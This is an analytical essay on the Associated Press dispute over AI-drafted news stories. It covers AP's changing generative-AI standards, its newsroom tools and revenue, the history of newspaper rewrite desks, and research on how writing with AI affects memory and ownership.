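Tani thought Rinehart had picked "the thorniest and, for the moment, least useful" applications of AI. He wanted media companies to concentrate on things that journalists cannot yet do, such as summarising enormous amounts of material, rather than on "helping" a few "proud writers" save a few minutes on their copy. His examples included a New York Times tool that summarises podcasts for its staff, and a news aggregator that Semafor built with Microsoft to find stories in other languages.

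Zach Seward, who runs AI projects in the New York Times newsroom, had made a similar case two years earlier. In ISOJ's *AI in the newsrooms* (2024), the transcript of a conference panel on which Rinehart also spoke, he said that generative AI is most powerful when it gives structure to messy existing material. For example, the engineer Vikram Oberoi had used a model to divide a New York City Council committee's nearly six-hour meeting into titled chapters with summaries, linked to the video. Seward said that models are far less likely to invent information in such tasks than when they produce text from nothing.

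One of the AP's AI tools transcribes podcasts and alerts reporters to keywords, and the agency used it to find out what Kash Patel, then the nominee for FBI director, had said on more than 100 podcasts, according to News Machines. No reporter could have listened to them all before a deadline.

Supporters of AI drafting have two decent replies. The first is that the time saved adds up for reporters who file many stories. Saving 24 minutes a story gives a Cleveland reporter who files 20 stories a week an extra workday, but it gives an AP reporter who files three only a little over an hour. So Tani could be right about the AP and Quinn about Lorain County.

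The second reply is that tools for finding stories create more work for people already short of time. This happened in Cleveland, and the AP has had a similar problem with Local Lede, a pilot tool that searches US government records for local story tips. Troy Thibodeaux, the AP's director of products and services, told News Machines that newsrooms found the tips interesting but had no time to pursue them. "What they really want is something they can publish," he said. Pursuing a tip is mostly reporting, so AI drafting would help these newsrooms only if it freed enough time from other work.

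Seward's point about invention is also weaker against Cleveland than it may seem, because the rewrite desk gives the model a reporter's notes and quotes. But the model still has to produce a good deal of new wording, and Atassi's remark that it tends to get quotes wrong suggests that the notes don't solve the problem.

### Klein's argument: the readers are leaving

Tani also pointed his readers to Charlotte Klein's *Inside the Media's Traffic Apocalypse*, which described a danger that faster writing would not remove. New York Magazine's Intelligencer published the article in July 2025, before the Cleveland experiment, so Klein was not replying to Quinn or Rinehart.

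Publishers used to rely on search engines and social networks to send them readers, and made money by showing those readers advertisements or selling them subscriptions. Facebook moved away from news in 2022, and X, formerly Twitter, now limits the reach of links to news. Google has begun to put AI summaries above its search results, so people can get an answer without visiting the site that reported it. A newsroom can therefore write twice as many stories and still lose readers.

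Some of the publishers in Klein's article had tried producing more articles. A former Business Insider employee said that when one article did well, the staff would write ten more on the same idea, and "nothing was hitting". Bustle, a lifestyle site, created a team to repeat a few sudden successes in search and dissolved it two months later. People wrote these articles, but readers who ignored them would presumably also ignore similar ones written by AI.

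Klein's sources disagreed about nearly everything except the need to reach readers directly, through apps, newsletters and habit. They also said that exclusive reporting and a distinctive voice still attract people. Both sides of the AP dispute can cite the second point, because Quinn's plan is meant to produce more original reporting, but a distinctive voice is what a newspaper is most likely to lose if ChatGPT writes its drafts.

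Chua said in Nieman Reports that the loss of traffic is "not even AI's fault". Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news sources, criticised articles that infer from a fall in visits that Google's AI must have caused it. One such article gave year-on-year falls of about 30% at CNN and nearly 40% at Business Insider and HuffPost. The criticism is fair, but losing 40% of its visits is a serious problem for a news site whatever the cause.

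A better reply to Klein is that AI drafting is meant to make stories cheaper to produce, which a newspaper with fewer readers needs. The page views Quinn reports for his AI-written podcast articles also suggest that cheaply produced text can still attract some traffic. But that traffic may not last if AI summaries replace the short, factual items that are easiest to automate.

Rinehart would probably accept most of Klein's argument. She told CJR in September 2023 that AI search would soon "upend" how people reach news sites, and that newsrooms needed newsletters, podcasts and apps of their own.

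### Whether Rinehart changed her mind

In October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Rinehart told Poynter, "We are not building tools to replace people." She said the AP was building tools to automate tasks, such as transcription, school lunch menus and some high school sports results, which she hoped would let journalists do "deeper, richer stories". She called the critical thinking that journalism requires "just not replaceable".

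In 2024 she was more guarded. She told the Local Media Association that news leaders should reassure worried staff "when they can" that newsrooms still very much need human journalists. The phrase "when they can" implies that some leaders will not be able to.

None of this contradicts her Slack messages about jobs. The reporter in her 2026 scenario still goes to the event and gets the quotes, and in no published excerpt does she say that newsrooms will need fewer reporters. But she has moved writing to the automated side of her distinction. In 2021 she spoke of automating lunch menus, and by 2026 she was describing how whole articles could be automated. A reporter who regards writing as half the job could reasonably feel that a tool that does the writing replaces half of their work.

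She did reverse her advice on writing itself. "Don't use ChatGPT to create articles," she told Gibbs in August 2023. "It will hallucinate. It's not a reporter." In the same interview she recommended an "80/20 rule", under which AI does the first 80% of the work and people do the rest. That rule is compatible with "pre-written" articles, so perhaps she already saw room for AI drafts that a person would finish. The models also improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, which would be a good reason to change her mind. She has not publicly explained the change.

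She also questioned whether AI would save time if people had to reread everything it produced. At the conference in April 2024, she presented a survey of almost 300 news people, who reported that AI gave them new work in editing and proofreading its output. She found many claims that AI tools made newsrooms more efficient but "no concrete evidence". The published Slack excerpts contain no new evidence on this.

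### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values. Chua and the NewsGuild would probably still disagree about how much journalists' jobs matter even if they agreed on everything AI can do. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Do reporters discover the point of a story, and the holes in it, by writing a full draft, or would an outline do?
- After people have checked an AI draft, does it contain more errors than a reporter's own, and does the checking use up the time saved?
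- How many editors really want AI-written articles, and will readers accept them or pay for them?
- When AI does save time, do employers spend it on reporting or on cutting staff, and can journalists change that by refusing or bargaining?

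## What the Associated Press allows, and what its customers want

The AP's official policy would not have fully pleased either Rinehart or the reporters who answered her. Staff may use AI for supporting tasks such as translating a story or suggesting a headline, but a journalist writes the story. The AP has loosened this policy at least twice since 2023. In the scenario that Tani attributed to Rinehart, a reporter collects quotes at an event and gives them to a model, which writes the story. The AP's 2023 rules clearly did not allow this, but its later rules are less clear.

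### Earnings stories from templates

The AP has used AI since at least 2014, according to Poynter (2023). It began automating reports on company earnings that year, long before ChatGPT existed. "AI" is a loose term for this kind of software, which works quite differently from a language model.

Earnings reports suit automation because the same few facts matter every quarter. Someone writes a template in advance, with gaps for the company's name, its profit and its profit a year earlier. The software fills the gaps from a data feed. It chooses between ready-made phrases by fixed rules, such as "rose" if the new figure is higher and "fell" if it is lower, so the same figures always produce the same sentence. If an imaginary company called Acme made $12 million this quarter and $10 million in the same quarter last year, the software might write "Acme's quarterly profit rose to $12 million from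 $10 million".

Software like this can't invent a quote, but it can still be wrong. If the feed lists a loss as a profit, the story will report a profit. The software will also miss anything nobody wrote a rule for, such as the chief executive resigning that morning. But an editor who finds a mistake can trace it to a figure or a rule, and correcting a faulty rule prevents the same mistake in every later story.

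A language model composes new sentences each time, so it can write up a council meeting without a template. For the same reason, it can make things up, and correcting one draft doesn't prevent errors in the next. The AP's experience since 2014 is therefore decent evidence for automating stories based on clean figures, but weak evidence about Rinehart's scenario, which starts with a notebook full of quotes.

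### The 2023 ban

The AP published rules on generative AI on 16 August 2023, a month after announcing that OpenAI would license part of its archive. In *Standards around generative AI*, Amanda Barrett, then the AP's vice president for standards and inclusion, wrote that staff could experiment with ChatGPT "with caution" but that "they do not use it to create publishable content".

She told staff to treat anything a generative AI tool produced as "unvetted source material". A chatbot's answer is then roughly like a tip from a stranger, which a reporter can follow up but has to confirm elsewhere. The AP also barred staff from using AI to add or remove anything in photos, video or audio, and urged them to keep confidential information out of AI tools.

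Rinehart's imagined reporter would have broken the first rule by publishing the model's article. Her softer version, in which AI only "pre-writes" the article, is less clearly a violation. A reporter could perhaps have asked ChatGPT for a draft as an experiment, confirmed every line and then written the story afresh, but that would take longer than writing the story without it. The advice about confidential information would have been another obstacle, because reporters' notes often contain things sources told them in confidence. Rinehart and her employer agreed at the time, since she was advising newsrooms that same month not to create articles with ChatGPT.

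Euronews (2023) reported that Barrett wanted the AP to enter the new phase "cautiously" and protect its journalism and credibility. She also wanted journalists to become familiar with the technology, since they would be covering it for years. In an AP story carried by Fortune (2023), she described the aim as "a little experimentation but also be safe". The AP never treated AI as something journalists should avoid, even when its rules were strictest.

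### Three exceptions in 2024

The AP relaxed the ban in 2024 "to allow for some experimentation", in the words of AP's *Updates to generative AI standards*. It named three uses, which *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes in more detail:

- **Spanish translation.** A model translates an English AP story, and a member of the Spanish translation staff edits the result. The AP promised to tell customers that it had used AI, because a translation can change a story considerably.
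- **Summaries.** After a journalist has written a story, a model summarises it and a journalist edits the summary where necessary.
- **Headlines.** A model suggests headlines for some stories, and an editor reviews them.

The AP attached two general conditions. The content has to begin with an AP journalist's work, and an AP journalist has to edit and vet the result before publication.

Rinehart's reporter could meet both conditions, because the quotes and notes are a journalist's work and the reporter or an editor would vet the draft. But the 2024 rules still prohibited her proposal, because writing a story from notes wasn't on the list and the AP allowed summaries only of stories that a journalist had already written. The AP could have permitted it by adding a fourth item to the list, without changing its stated principles.

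The AP also changed how it described its journalists' work. In 2023 Barrett gave their central role as "gathering, evaluating and ordering facts into news stories". The 2024 version is "gathering, evaluating and editing news stories". Both versions include the assurance that this role "will not change". Ordering facts into a story is a fair description of writing one, and the 2024 version leaves it out. One verb is weak evidence, and somebody may have changed it without much thought, but the new wording no longer excludes AI drafting.

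### The 2026 revision

The AP revised its standards again in 2026, within about five months of the Slack dispute. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), a brief notice dated 26 July, relays an account of the changes from the website Digwatch. The exact date of the AP's announcement is uncertain. White (2026), in *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI*, listed an AP announcement on the standards in a roundup of media news on 19 October. This may be the July revision or a later one.

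AP journalists may now use AI for early-stage research, translation, transcription and document summaries, according to MediaPost. They may also use it for grammar, spelling, headlines, story summaries and making stories easier to find through search engines. The AP says AI cannot replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review everything the AI produces.

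Writing a story is not listed among the permitted uses or among the things AI cannot replace. AI drafting is probably still off limits, because a list this detailed would surely mention it if it were allowed. Permitting help with grammar and spelling also implies that the journalist has already written something to correct.

The stated limits are less of a barrier. Rinehart's reporter does the original reporting, and could also verify the sources and check the facts. The remaining limit is editorial judgement. Bauder, the AP's media writer, regards choosing how to tell a story as part of a reporter's job, and on that view a reporter who lets a model pick the opening gives up some editorial judgement. Rinehart could reply that the reporter exercises judgement by accepting or changing the opening. A second-hand summary of a few sentences isn't enough to tell which view better fits the AP's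 standards.

News Machines reported that the AP's standards team planned to review the rules monthly and update them every six months. That is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but it also means AP reporters can't count on the current bans lasting.

Some news organisations have used the AP's standards as a resource for their own, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop AI guidelines*. The AP's Stylebook, a widely used guide to news writing, also has a chapter on AI, but it explains how to cover the technology rather than how to use it. The May 2026 edition added an entry on "AI slop", which it describes as low-quality, mass-produced online content made with AI, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). An AP reporter had used the word "slop" to criticise Rinehart's idea in March.

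### Why stop at the first draft?

It seems odd at first to trust a model to translate a story into Spanish but not to write it, because a translation is also a full-length text in which the model can get a quote wrong.

The best defence is that the 2024 exceptions all start from a finished article. The person checking a headline compares ten words with that article, and the translator can check the translation against the English text line by line. But an editor checking a draft made from notes has only the notes, which may be fragmentary and which only the reporter fully understands. If the draft says the mayor "refused" to comment when she just didn't ring back, the editor may not be able to tell from the notes.

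The AP also has more to lose than a single newspaper, because its customers republish its articles. It produces about 2,000 a day, ten times as many as the New York Times, according to News Machines. If AI drafting left an invented quote in only one article in a thousand, the AP would send out two such articles a day, each to many outlets, and could correct them only after those outlets had printed them.

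The uses that the AP added in 2026 fit this defence less well. Early-stage research happens before there is an article to compare with the output. It can also influence which leads a reporter follows, and editors review drafts before publication but not the stories a reporter didn't pursue. With document summaries, the reporter should discover anything the model invented on opening the document, but may never learn of a crucial paragraph that the model overlooked.

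This suggests that the AP is protecting writing from AI partly for reasons other than accuracy, such as its reporters' feelings and its customers' wishes. Both reasons are legitimate, and they don't make limited use a bad policy, but neither would persuade an editor in Lorain County who has no one to send to a meeting.

### What the AP's own tools do

The News Machines article is the fullest public description of the AP's tools and how the AP avoids AI-written articles. It draws on an interview with Thibodeaux, the AP's products director. According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude did additional research and wrote the first draft. The article is also very flattering to the AP, so its details warrant a little caution.

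Thibodeaux said his team starts by asking journalists what they would rather not do. The podcast monitor began when the reporters who cover democracy complained that they were "drowning in podcasts". After it helped with the story about Kash Patel's podcast appearances, the AP credited Ernest Kung, the product manager who had built the monitor, at the end of the article. This was the first time the AP had credited an AI product manager in that way. The three reporters kept the byline.

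The team built another tool for the Kennedy assassination files. In March 2025 the Trump administration released about 2,200 files, totalling more than 63,000 pages, and news organisations wanted to know quickly whether they contained anything new. The AP's software summarised the documents and picked out passages that were no longer blacked out, which were the most likely to contain new information. Reporters then read what it had found. The AP kept the tool for future document releases.

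Neither tool writes anything for publication, and both do the sort of work Tani wanted AI to do. Even angry AP reporters would find it hard to resent them.

The AP's editorial assistant comes closer to Rinehart's scenario. It runs on OpenAI's technology, and the AP keeps it separate from its editing and publishing system so that staff can experiment. It translates English into Spanish, suggests headlines, turns stories into bullet points and produces "write-throughs" of developing stories.

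A write-through is a complete new version of a story that replaces earlier ones. When a bridge collapses, for example, a news agency may send out a single sentence, then a few paragraphs. An hour later it sends a write-through that combines what reporters have learned, perhaps with a new opening because the number of deaths now matters more than the collapse. Someone has to decide what to move up, what to cut and which early details were wrong, and those decisions are a large part of writing a news story.

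A model that produces write-throughs therefore does much of what Rinehart proposed, except that it starts from a journalist's earlier version rather than from notes. Write-throughs were not among the AP's three exceptions in 2024, and MediaPost does not mention them among the uses permitted in 2026. No published account shows that the AP has sent customers an AI-written write-through, and the model may never have gone beyond testing. But the AP was at least testing AI on the body of a story while its public guidance covered only translations, summaries and headlines.

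In September 2026 the AP and Reuters proposed a common standard that would let different newsroom AI tools exchange information. *Can a shared "language" for AI tools fix the newsroom's context problem?* (Kunova, 2026) reports that the tools work well separately but journalists have to connect them by hand. The aim is to connect the whole process from newsgathering to publication. Connected tools don't have to write stories, but once a transcript can pass automatically to a headline tool, the first draft is the obvious missing step between them. Leaving it to a person then becomes more of a choice and less of a technical necessity.

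### The customers who refuse AI

When Thibodeaux began introducing language models, some AP staff feared for their jobs. News Machines reported that some members and customers wanted "nothing that AI has touched" in the news they received. The AP responded by refusing to send out AI-generated images and requiring a journalist to review everything before it reached customers.

That falls short of what the customers had asked for, because AI has still touched a Spanish translation that a model produces and a person edits. Either those customers softened their position or the AP decided that human review was enough. Rinehart was still describing similar objections in March 2025, and said the AP had "to listen to that". Neither she nor Thibodeaux said how many customers objected or named any of them, so the claim is no better supported than Rinehart's later one that "MANY" editors prefer AI-written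 articles.

The objection makes commercial sense, though. A newspaper that runs an AP story from Jakarta has no access to the reporter's notes and can't check a suspicious quote itself, so it pays the AP to do the checking. A chatbot subscription also costs far less than an AP contract, so copy that seems to come from a chatbot makes the contract harder to justify.

### The customers who want finished stories

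Local Lede, the AP's tool for finding local stories in federal records, met a different demand. The AP developed it with a company called Applied XL. The tool monitors more than 430 federal agencies for actions that could interest people in a particular place. If the Environmental Protection Agency fines a company, for instance, the tool factors in the size of the fine and whether the company has broken the rules before. It then identifies where the company has its headquarters or employs a lot of people, and sends newsrooms there a tip with phone numbers to call.

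The AP expanded the pilot from five organisations to ten states, but Thibodeaux told News Machines that it "still needs improvement" and might not survive. The tool was often poor at identifying what was newsworthy, especially for very small places. Even when the tips were good, short-staffed newsrooms wanted finished copy instead.

An earlier AP tool for local papers, Minutes, did better. It transcribes recordings of public meetings and sends the reporter the keywords it finds. Minutes helps reporters with work they already have, such as covering two meetings on the same night, while Local Lede gives busy reporters another story to cover.

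The Local Lede newsrooms asked for publishable stories, but in Thibodeaux's account they didn't say who or what should write them, so their request doesn't necessarily support Rinehart. They might have been delighted with copy from an AP reporter. But AI is the cheapest way to turn hundreds of federal notices into articles, and the AP can hardly afford to assign reporters to thousands of small fines for customers who pay it less each year. If it wants to give these newsrooms finished stories, it will probably have to choose between a language model and simple templates, which might work well for a notice of a fine.

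### The money from technology companies

The customers who most need cheap copy no longer provide most of the AP's income. The share from big newspaper companies has fallen to 10% and may shrink further, because Lee Enterprises, which publishes the Buffalo News and the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, has sought to leave its contract early, according to Bauder and Lichtenberg. "We're not a newspaper company," Julie Pace, the AP's executive editor, told them.

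The AP's revenue from technology companies has tripled in four years, but the AP has not disclosed the starting figure. If its total revenue stayed level and these companies supplied 4% of it at the start, they now supply 12%, more than the big newspaper groups do. If they started at 1%, they now supply 3%, and the growth rate exaggerates their importance.

The AP's best-known deals give buyers different things. Its two-year agreement with OpenAI, made in July 2023, covered part of its text archive going back to 1985. In return, the AP got access to OpenAI's technology and expertise. The AP could also change the terms if another publisher struck a better deal, according to News Machines, which attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. Thibodeaux described the deal as lasting "a limited time", with "some continuing agreements".

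Google and Apple wanted current news. Google's 2025 contract for news to supply its Gemini chatbot was its first with a news publisher, according to Bauder and Lichtenberg. Apple's agreement, which the AP announced on 30 November 2026, makes AP news available through Siri AI, the new version of Apple's voice assistant. An archive deal can bring in money for work the AP finished decades ago. Deals for current news give the AP a much better reason to keep paying reporters, because a chatbot can answer questions about today's news only if someone reports it today.

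Technology companies that buy AP news give the agency less reason to protect its reporters' prose. Kristin Heitmann, the AP's chief revenue officer, said in the announcement of the Apple deal that technology companies rely on the AP because "accurate answers start with factual, nonpartisan and independent reporting". That is an argument for human reporting, but a chatbot usually answers in its own words, and its user may never read the sentences an AP journalist wrote. The company buying the news wants facts that are correct, recent and easy for a computer to use, and has no obvious reason to care whether the opening paragraph is well written.

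Several of the AP's other growing businesses don't depend on prose either. In March 2026 it agreed to sell US election data to Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, and it has set up a division to sell data to the financial and advertising industries. It has also doubled its number of US video journalists since 2022. For an AP reporter who considers clear writing essential to the agency, these changes may be a bigger threat than a Slack message about language models.

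AI also costs the AP money. Its editorial assistant relies on OpenAI, so the AP is a customer of a company it also supplies. At South by Southwest in 2025, Rinehart said that most AI experiments make money only for the AI companies, not for news organisations. She wanted news organisations to have "a real stake" in the profits from AI, according to News Machines. Her frustration is understandable, and her claim casts some doubt on the idea that a local paper short of money can solve its problems by buying more AI.

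Pace has argued that visible human work is good for business. She told Bauder and Lichtenberg that readers can associate a story with "a real person who is often quite experienced", which she thought built credibility amid so much misinformation. The News Media Guild, the union for AP journalists, wants the company to go further and market its stories as ones that people "always will" create. This guarantee would appeal to the customers who want no AI involvement, but it would stop the AP from using a language model to write the finished stories that the Local Lede newsrooms asked for. It would also be awkward for an agency that has been automating earnings reports since 2014.

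## Whether reporting and writing can be separated

Rinehart told AP staff that reporting and writing were "two different skill sets" and that one person rarely has both. Her remark can mean that somebody may be good at one and bad at the other, or that one person can find out what happened and another can write it up. It can also mean that a newsroom loses nothing by dividing the work this way. The case for AI drafting depends on something close to this last claim, at least for routine stories, but it has the weakest support of the three.

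Few people dispute that reporting and writing are different skills. Persuading a nervous clerk to explain a budget takes a different talent from putting thirty facts into a sensible order. It is less clear that few people have both. Nobody in the dispute has counted, and Fast Company Middle East says there are "plenty who are good at both". The answer largely depends on the standard of writing required. Few reporters write prose that anyone would read for pleasure, but a great many can write a clear 400-word account of a council meeting, and agency reporters do it every day. Rinehart's proposal concerned routine stories like these, for which her claim that good writers are rare is weakest.

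### The old rewrite desk

American newspapers divided reporting from writing for much of the 20th century. The City News Bureau of Chicago, a news agency that opened in 1890 and belonged to the city's main newspapers, is a well-documented example. Its young reporters covered police stations, courts and fires around the clock so that the papers' better-paid staff didn't have to. The reporters phoned in what they found to a rewriter at the office, who wrote the story. The columnist Mike Royko and the investigative reporter Seymour Hersh started there, according to Deseret News' *Legendary news service in Chicago ending its run* (2005).

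The rewriters did much more than write. In *Book review*, an article about a history of the bureau, Reardon quotes Adrienne Drell, who was new to the job in the mid-1970s when she became the first reporter to reach a double murder at a school. She called the office from a neighbour's phone, and the rewriter, John Gorman, asked her whether there was blood, whether it left a trail, what the victims were wearing and whether she had seen a knife. Drell said his questions taught her "everything about journalism that I had never learned" during her master's degree in English. Reardon, who also worked at the bureau, once had to ring the police back three times before he could answer all of Gorman's questions.

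Some rewriters did their own reporting. Time magazine described how an editor at the New York Evening Post handed Arthur McCullough, a rewrite man, a short bulletin about a fire near Times Square. McCullough looked up the building in a telephone directory arranged by address and called a number there, but it was disconnected. He then tried another number in the building until somebody answered.

Dictation was a different arrangement, although people often confuse the two. Wink's *A note of thanks to all the editors of the world* describes reporters who composed a finished story aloud over the phone while someone at the office took it down and tidied it. Those reporters were still writing, even though they weren't typing, so we can learn little from dictation about whether a newsroom can take writing away from reporters.

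The history shows that one person can report a news story and another can write it, and thousands of decent stories must have been produced this way. But in the good examples, the writer kept interrupting the reporter with questions. Gorman saw that his paragraph lacked information about the knife, so he sent someone to find out. The reporting improved because someone was trying to write it up.

Not every rewriter was like Gorman, though. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Rewrite men are legends of journalism history* recalls one at the Los Angeles Times whose "improvisations" other editors had to remove. Some questions weren't useful, either. American Journalism Review collected several that desk editors asked rewriters, including one about the sex of a horse that had trampled a girl.

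A language model given a page of notes and asked for a story will normally write it. An editor could tell the model to list what is missing first, and a current model would probably produce a respectable list. The editor could also question the reporter directly. The published accounts of the Cleveland desk don't describe Newman, its rewrite specialist, sending reporters back with questions, though he may well do so. Drown told CJR that the system works "as long as we do our due diligence" and she supplies the right information. That leaves the reporter to notice what is missing, whereas City News had a second person to do this.

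### When the writer overrules the reporter

Dividing the work can also go wrong for the opposite reason, that the writer has too many ideas of his own. In 1963 Charles Mohr, Time's bureau chief for Southeast Asia, sent New York a report on whether American officials or the Saigon press corps were right about the war. His friend Neil Sheehan, who also reported from Saigon, told the Academy of Achievement that it began "The war in Vietnam is being lost". Sheehan said the editors threw the report away and concocted a story accusing the Saigon reporters of making things up in a hotel bar. Mohr resigned.

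Time's *Foreign Correspondents* described the reporters as hardworking but so close-knit that their dispatches reinforced a shared and very critical judgement. It conceded that they had been right about the deterioration of South Vietnam's government.

Mohr's case is extreme, and part of the reason for the change was that his editors disliked his conclusion. A language model has no such stake in a county budget. Cleveland's rule that reporters get the final say would also have protected Mohr, who had no say at all. But his editors could replace his opening sentence with nearly the opposite because the story was being written by someone who hadn't been there. With AI drafting, Cleveland's rule works only if the reporter notices that the emphasis has changed and cares enough to change it back.

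### Two openings for one council meeting

Suppose a reporter comes back from a council meeting in Marlow, an invented town, with these notes:

- Council voted 5–2 to sell Elm Street fire station for $900,000. One bidder.
- Mayor: money will go on two new ambulances.
- Fire chief: trucks will take seven minutes to reach the east side, up from four.
- About 30 residents there, most of them against.

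The story could open: "Marlow will get two new ambulances with the $900,000 from selling a fire station, the mayor said on Tuesday after the council approved the sale." It could also open: "The council voted on Tuesday to sell a fire station, which the fire chief says will add three minutes to emergency calls on Marlow's east side."

Both sentences fit the notes, and an editor could defend either, but they would give readers quite different ideas of what the council had done. To choose between them, a writer needs to know whether the chief tends to exaggerate when his budget is at stake, whether this mayor usually keeps his promises and whether a house on the east side burned down last winter. None of that is in the notes, but a reporter who has covered Marlow for two years knows most of it. A newsroom could let the model search its old stories, which would turn up the fire but probably not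 the mayor's reputation.

Anyone who tries to write a paragraph about the sale from "One bidder" will soon want to know who the bidder is, and will call to find out. A rewriter like Gorman would have asked before the reporter had finished dictating. A model could easily write "the only bidder" in the fifth paragraph without asking. That sentence would be accurate, but both openings would be wrong if the bidder turned out to be a councillor's brother.

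A reporter who outlines the story first, as Drown says she does, has already chosen between the two openings. A reporter who sends only the notes can only decide whether to object to the model's opening, which is a much weaker form of control. Checking for errors won't help, because the sentence about ambulances contains none, and a reporter with three more stories to file has good reason to leave it alone.

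Nick Diakopoulos, the Northwestern researcher, told The Washington Post that if a paper comes to rely on AI for much of its writing, people may know what happened but "won't have a good sense of why what happened matters". The ambulance opening would have this effect on Marlow even if every statement in it were true.

The AP has its own legend about leads, the opening sentences of news stories. After one debate, a Boston Globe reporter called out to Walter Mears, who covered presidential campaigns for the agency, "What's the lead, Walter?" The question became a catchphrase, according to the AP's obituary of Mears, which The Independent carried. A passage from the obituary in Outside the Beltway explains that it was safer for other reporters to know Mears's lead because their editors would see it on the wire before they had filed their own stories.

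Mears's experience supports the AP reporters who objected to Rinehart's remark. He wrote debate stories while the debates were still going on, so he had to decide what mattered and put it into words at the same moment. But the anecdote also shows that human reporters don't always judge independently, since a busload of them wanted to copy his lead. Reporters who accept a model's lead would be doing something similar, except that the model, unlike Mears, wouldn't have watched the debate.

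### Experiments on writing with AI

The idea that people work out what they think by writing is old, and many writers believe it about themselves. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), an interview study of student writers, quotes one who said, "Writing itself is how I clarify my argument". Without it, the student said, "I don't really understand what I'm saying". Another student thought that if academic writing was reliable, it didn't really matter who had chosen the words. Both may be right about themselves, since how much writing helps someone think varies with the person and the story.

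*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the most famous experiment. The team had 54 people write essays in three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one had no tools. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which the ChatGPT users and the people who had worked without tools switched conditions. Sensors on the scalp recorded brain activity throughout.

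The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, 15 of its 18 members struggled to quote from what they had just written, and by the third session six still couldn't do it correctly. The other groups had little trouble.

This result sounds alarming, but it attracted more attention than the evidence justified. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into it. In *Comment on*, a critique of the experiment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that such a study needs about 159 participants. They also pointed out that reciting a sentence is not the same as understanding an argument. The experimenters had asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.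 The search-engine group could quote as well as the group with no tools, so outside help itself did not seem to be the problem. The critics found no strong evidence that using a language model harmed performance itself.

One of their objections is that participants complained of being short of time, which may have made them rely on ChatGPT more than they normally would. Time pressure is a flaw in a study of education, but it makes the experiment more like a newsroom. A more important difference from journalism is that the essay writers hadn't done any reporting. A reporter who has spent two hours in a council chamber remembers much of the meeting, whoever writes the story.

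A larger and better-designed experiment tested whether people remember which ideas were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 adults for short ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants had a chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later they saw the sentences again and had to say whether each idea was their own or came with AI support.

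| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Estimated chance of naming the idea's source correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | AI-assisted | 64.0% |
| AI-assisted | Participant | 37.7% |
| AI-assisted | AI-assisted | 79.3% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time. Participants did only somewhat better than that when the chatbot had put their own idea into words. They did worse than guessing when they had put the chatbot's idea into words, because they tended to claim the idea as theirs. On average, they overestimated how well they had done. But they had not forgotten the work altogether. Their estimated chance of recognising an item was 97.6% when they had done everything themselves and 94.7% when AI had helped with only the sentence.

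A participant who supplied an idea for the AI to write up resembles a reporter who chooses the angle and lets the model write, and one who put the AI's idea in their own words resembles a reporter who takes the model's angle and reworks the draft. But these were 40 one-sentence answers about matters nobody had a stake in, and a reporter would surely remember a real story better. A reporter could also forget where an idea came from and still understand it. The result matters mainly for accountability, because if a reader asks who decided that Marlow's story was about ambulances, the reporter may honestly give the wrong answer.

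*Feels like thinking* (Requarth, 2026) raises the same doubt about opinion writers. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI on a Wall Street Journal article but insisted, "It's my message." Requarth questions whether someone in that position can know that the message is their own. A simple remedy for reporters is to write down the lead before opening the chatbot.

*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) comes closer to drafting from notes. Participants highlighted passages as they read, and an AI system used the highlights to help them write. A comparison group worked without that personalised help. The group with personalised help scored 0.92 on a measure of reliance on the AI, against 0.71 for the comparison group, a large difference by the usual standards of psychology. They also edited less actively, produced shorter drafts and felt less autonomy and ownership. In a separate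 experiment, *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) similarly found that AI assistance led writers to keep more AI text and edit less.

In the highlighting experiment, the people who relied more on the AI felt that their drafts were less their own, yet they changed them less. They may have done so because the drafts were good and needed less editing, but they did not rate the AI's performance significantly higher. This is a concern for a system in which the reporter's final read is supposed to be the safeguard.

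None of these experiments tested reporters writing up events they had attended, which is the comparison needed here. A newsroom could make it at little expense by randomly assigning either the reporter or the model to write each routine story, then counting the extra phone calls each reporter made before publication. If writing exposes gaps in the reporting, reporters who write their own stories should make more calls.

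### How beginners learn

Recruits at the City News Bureau handed their notes to somebody else to write up and still learned a great deal, which seems to count against the claim that beginners must write in order to learn reporting. Some even became famous for their prose. Anne Keegan, who started there in the 1960s, went on to be a columnist at the Chicago Tribune. People remember the successes among the bureau's roughly 2,000 reporters and not the ones who gave up. But Reardon and Drell say they learned from having to answer a rewriter's questions, and from going back for the facts when they couldn't. A beginner who sends notes to a model and gets back a smooth draft misses that lesson unless an editor asks those questions.

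Another problem is how reporters would learn to write. A reader of the newsletter *AI Didn't Write This* said filing stories as a young reporter was the backbone of an education in plain prose, and asked how anyone would now learn it without paying $50,000 for a writing degree. Another reader answered that the Watergate reporter Bob Woodward hadn't refused to use a photocopier: "The tool changed. The judgment didn't." But AI that writes a story also chooses its opening sentence, which a photocopier doesn't do.

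Research on other skills gives beginners some reason to worry. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) argues that people who accept AI text with few changes lose practice in forming arguments and combining ideas. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. The sample is large and the setting is real, but the analysis covered students doing exercises rather than reporters writing stories.

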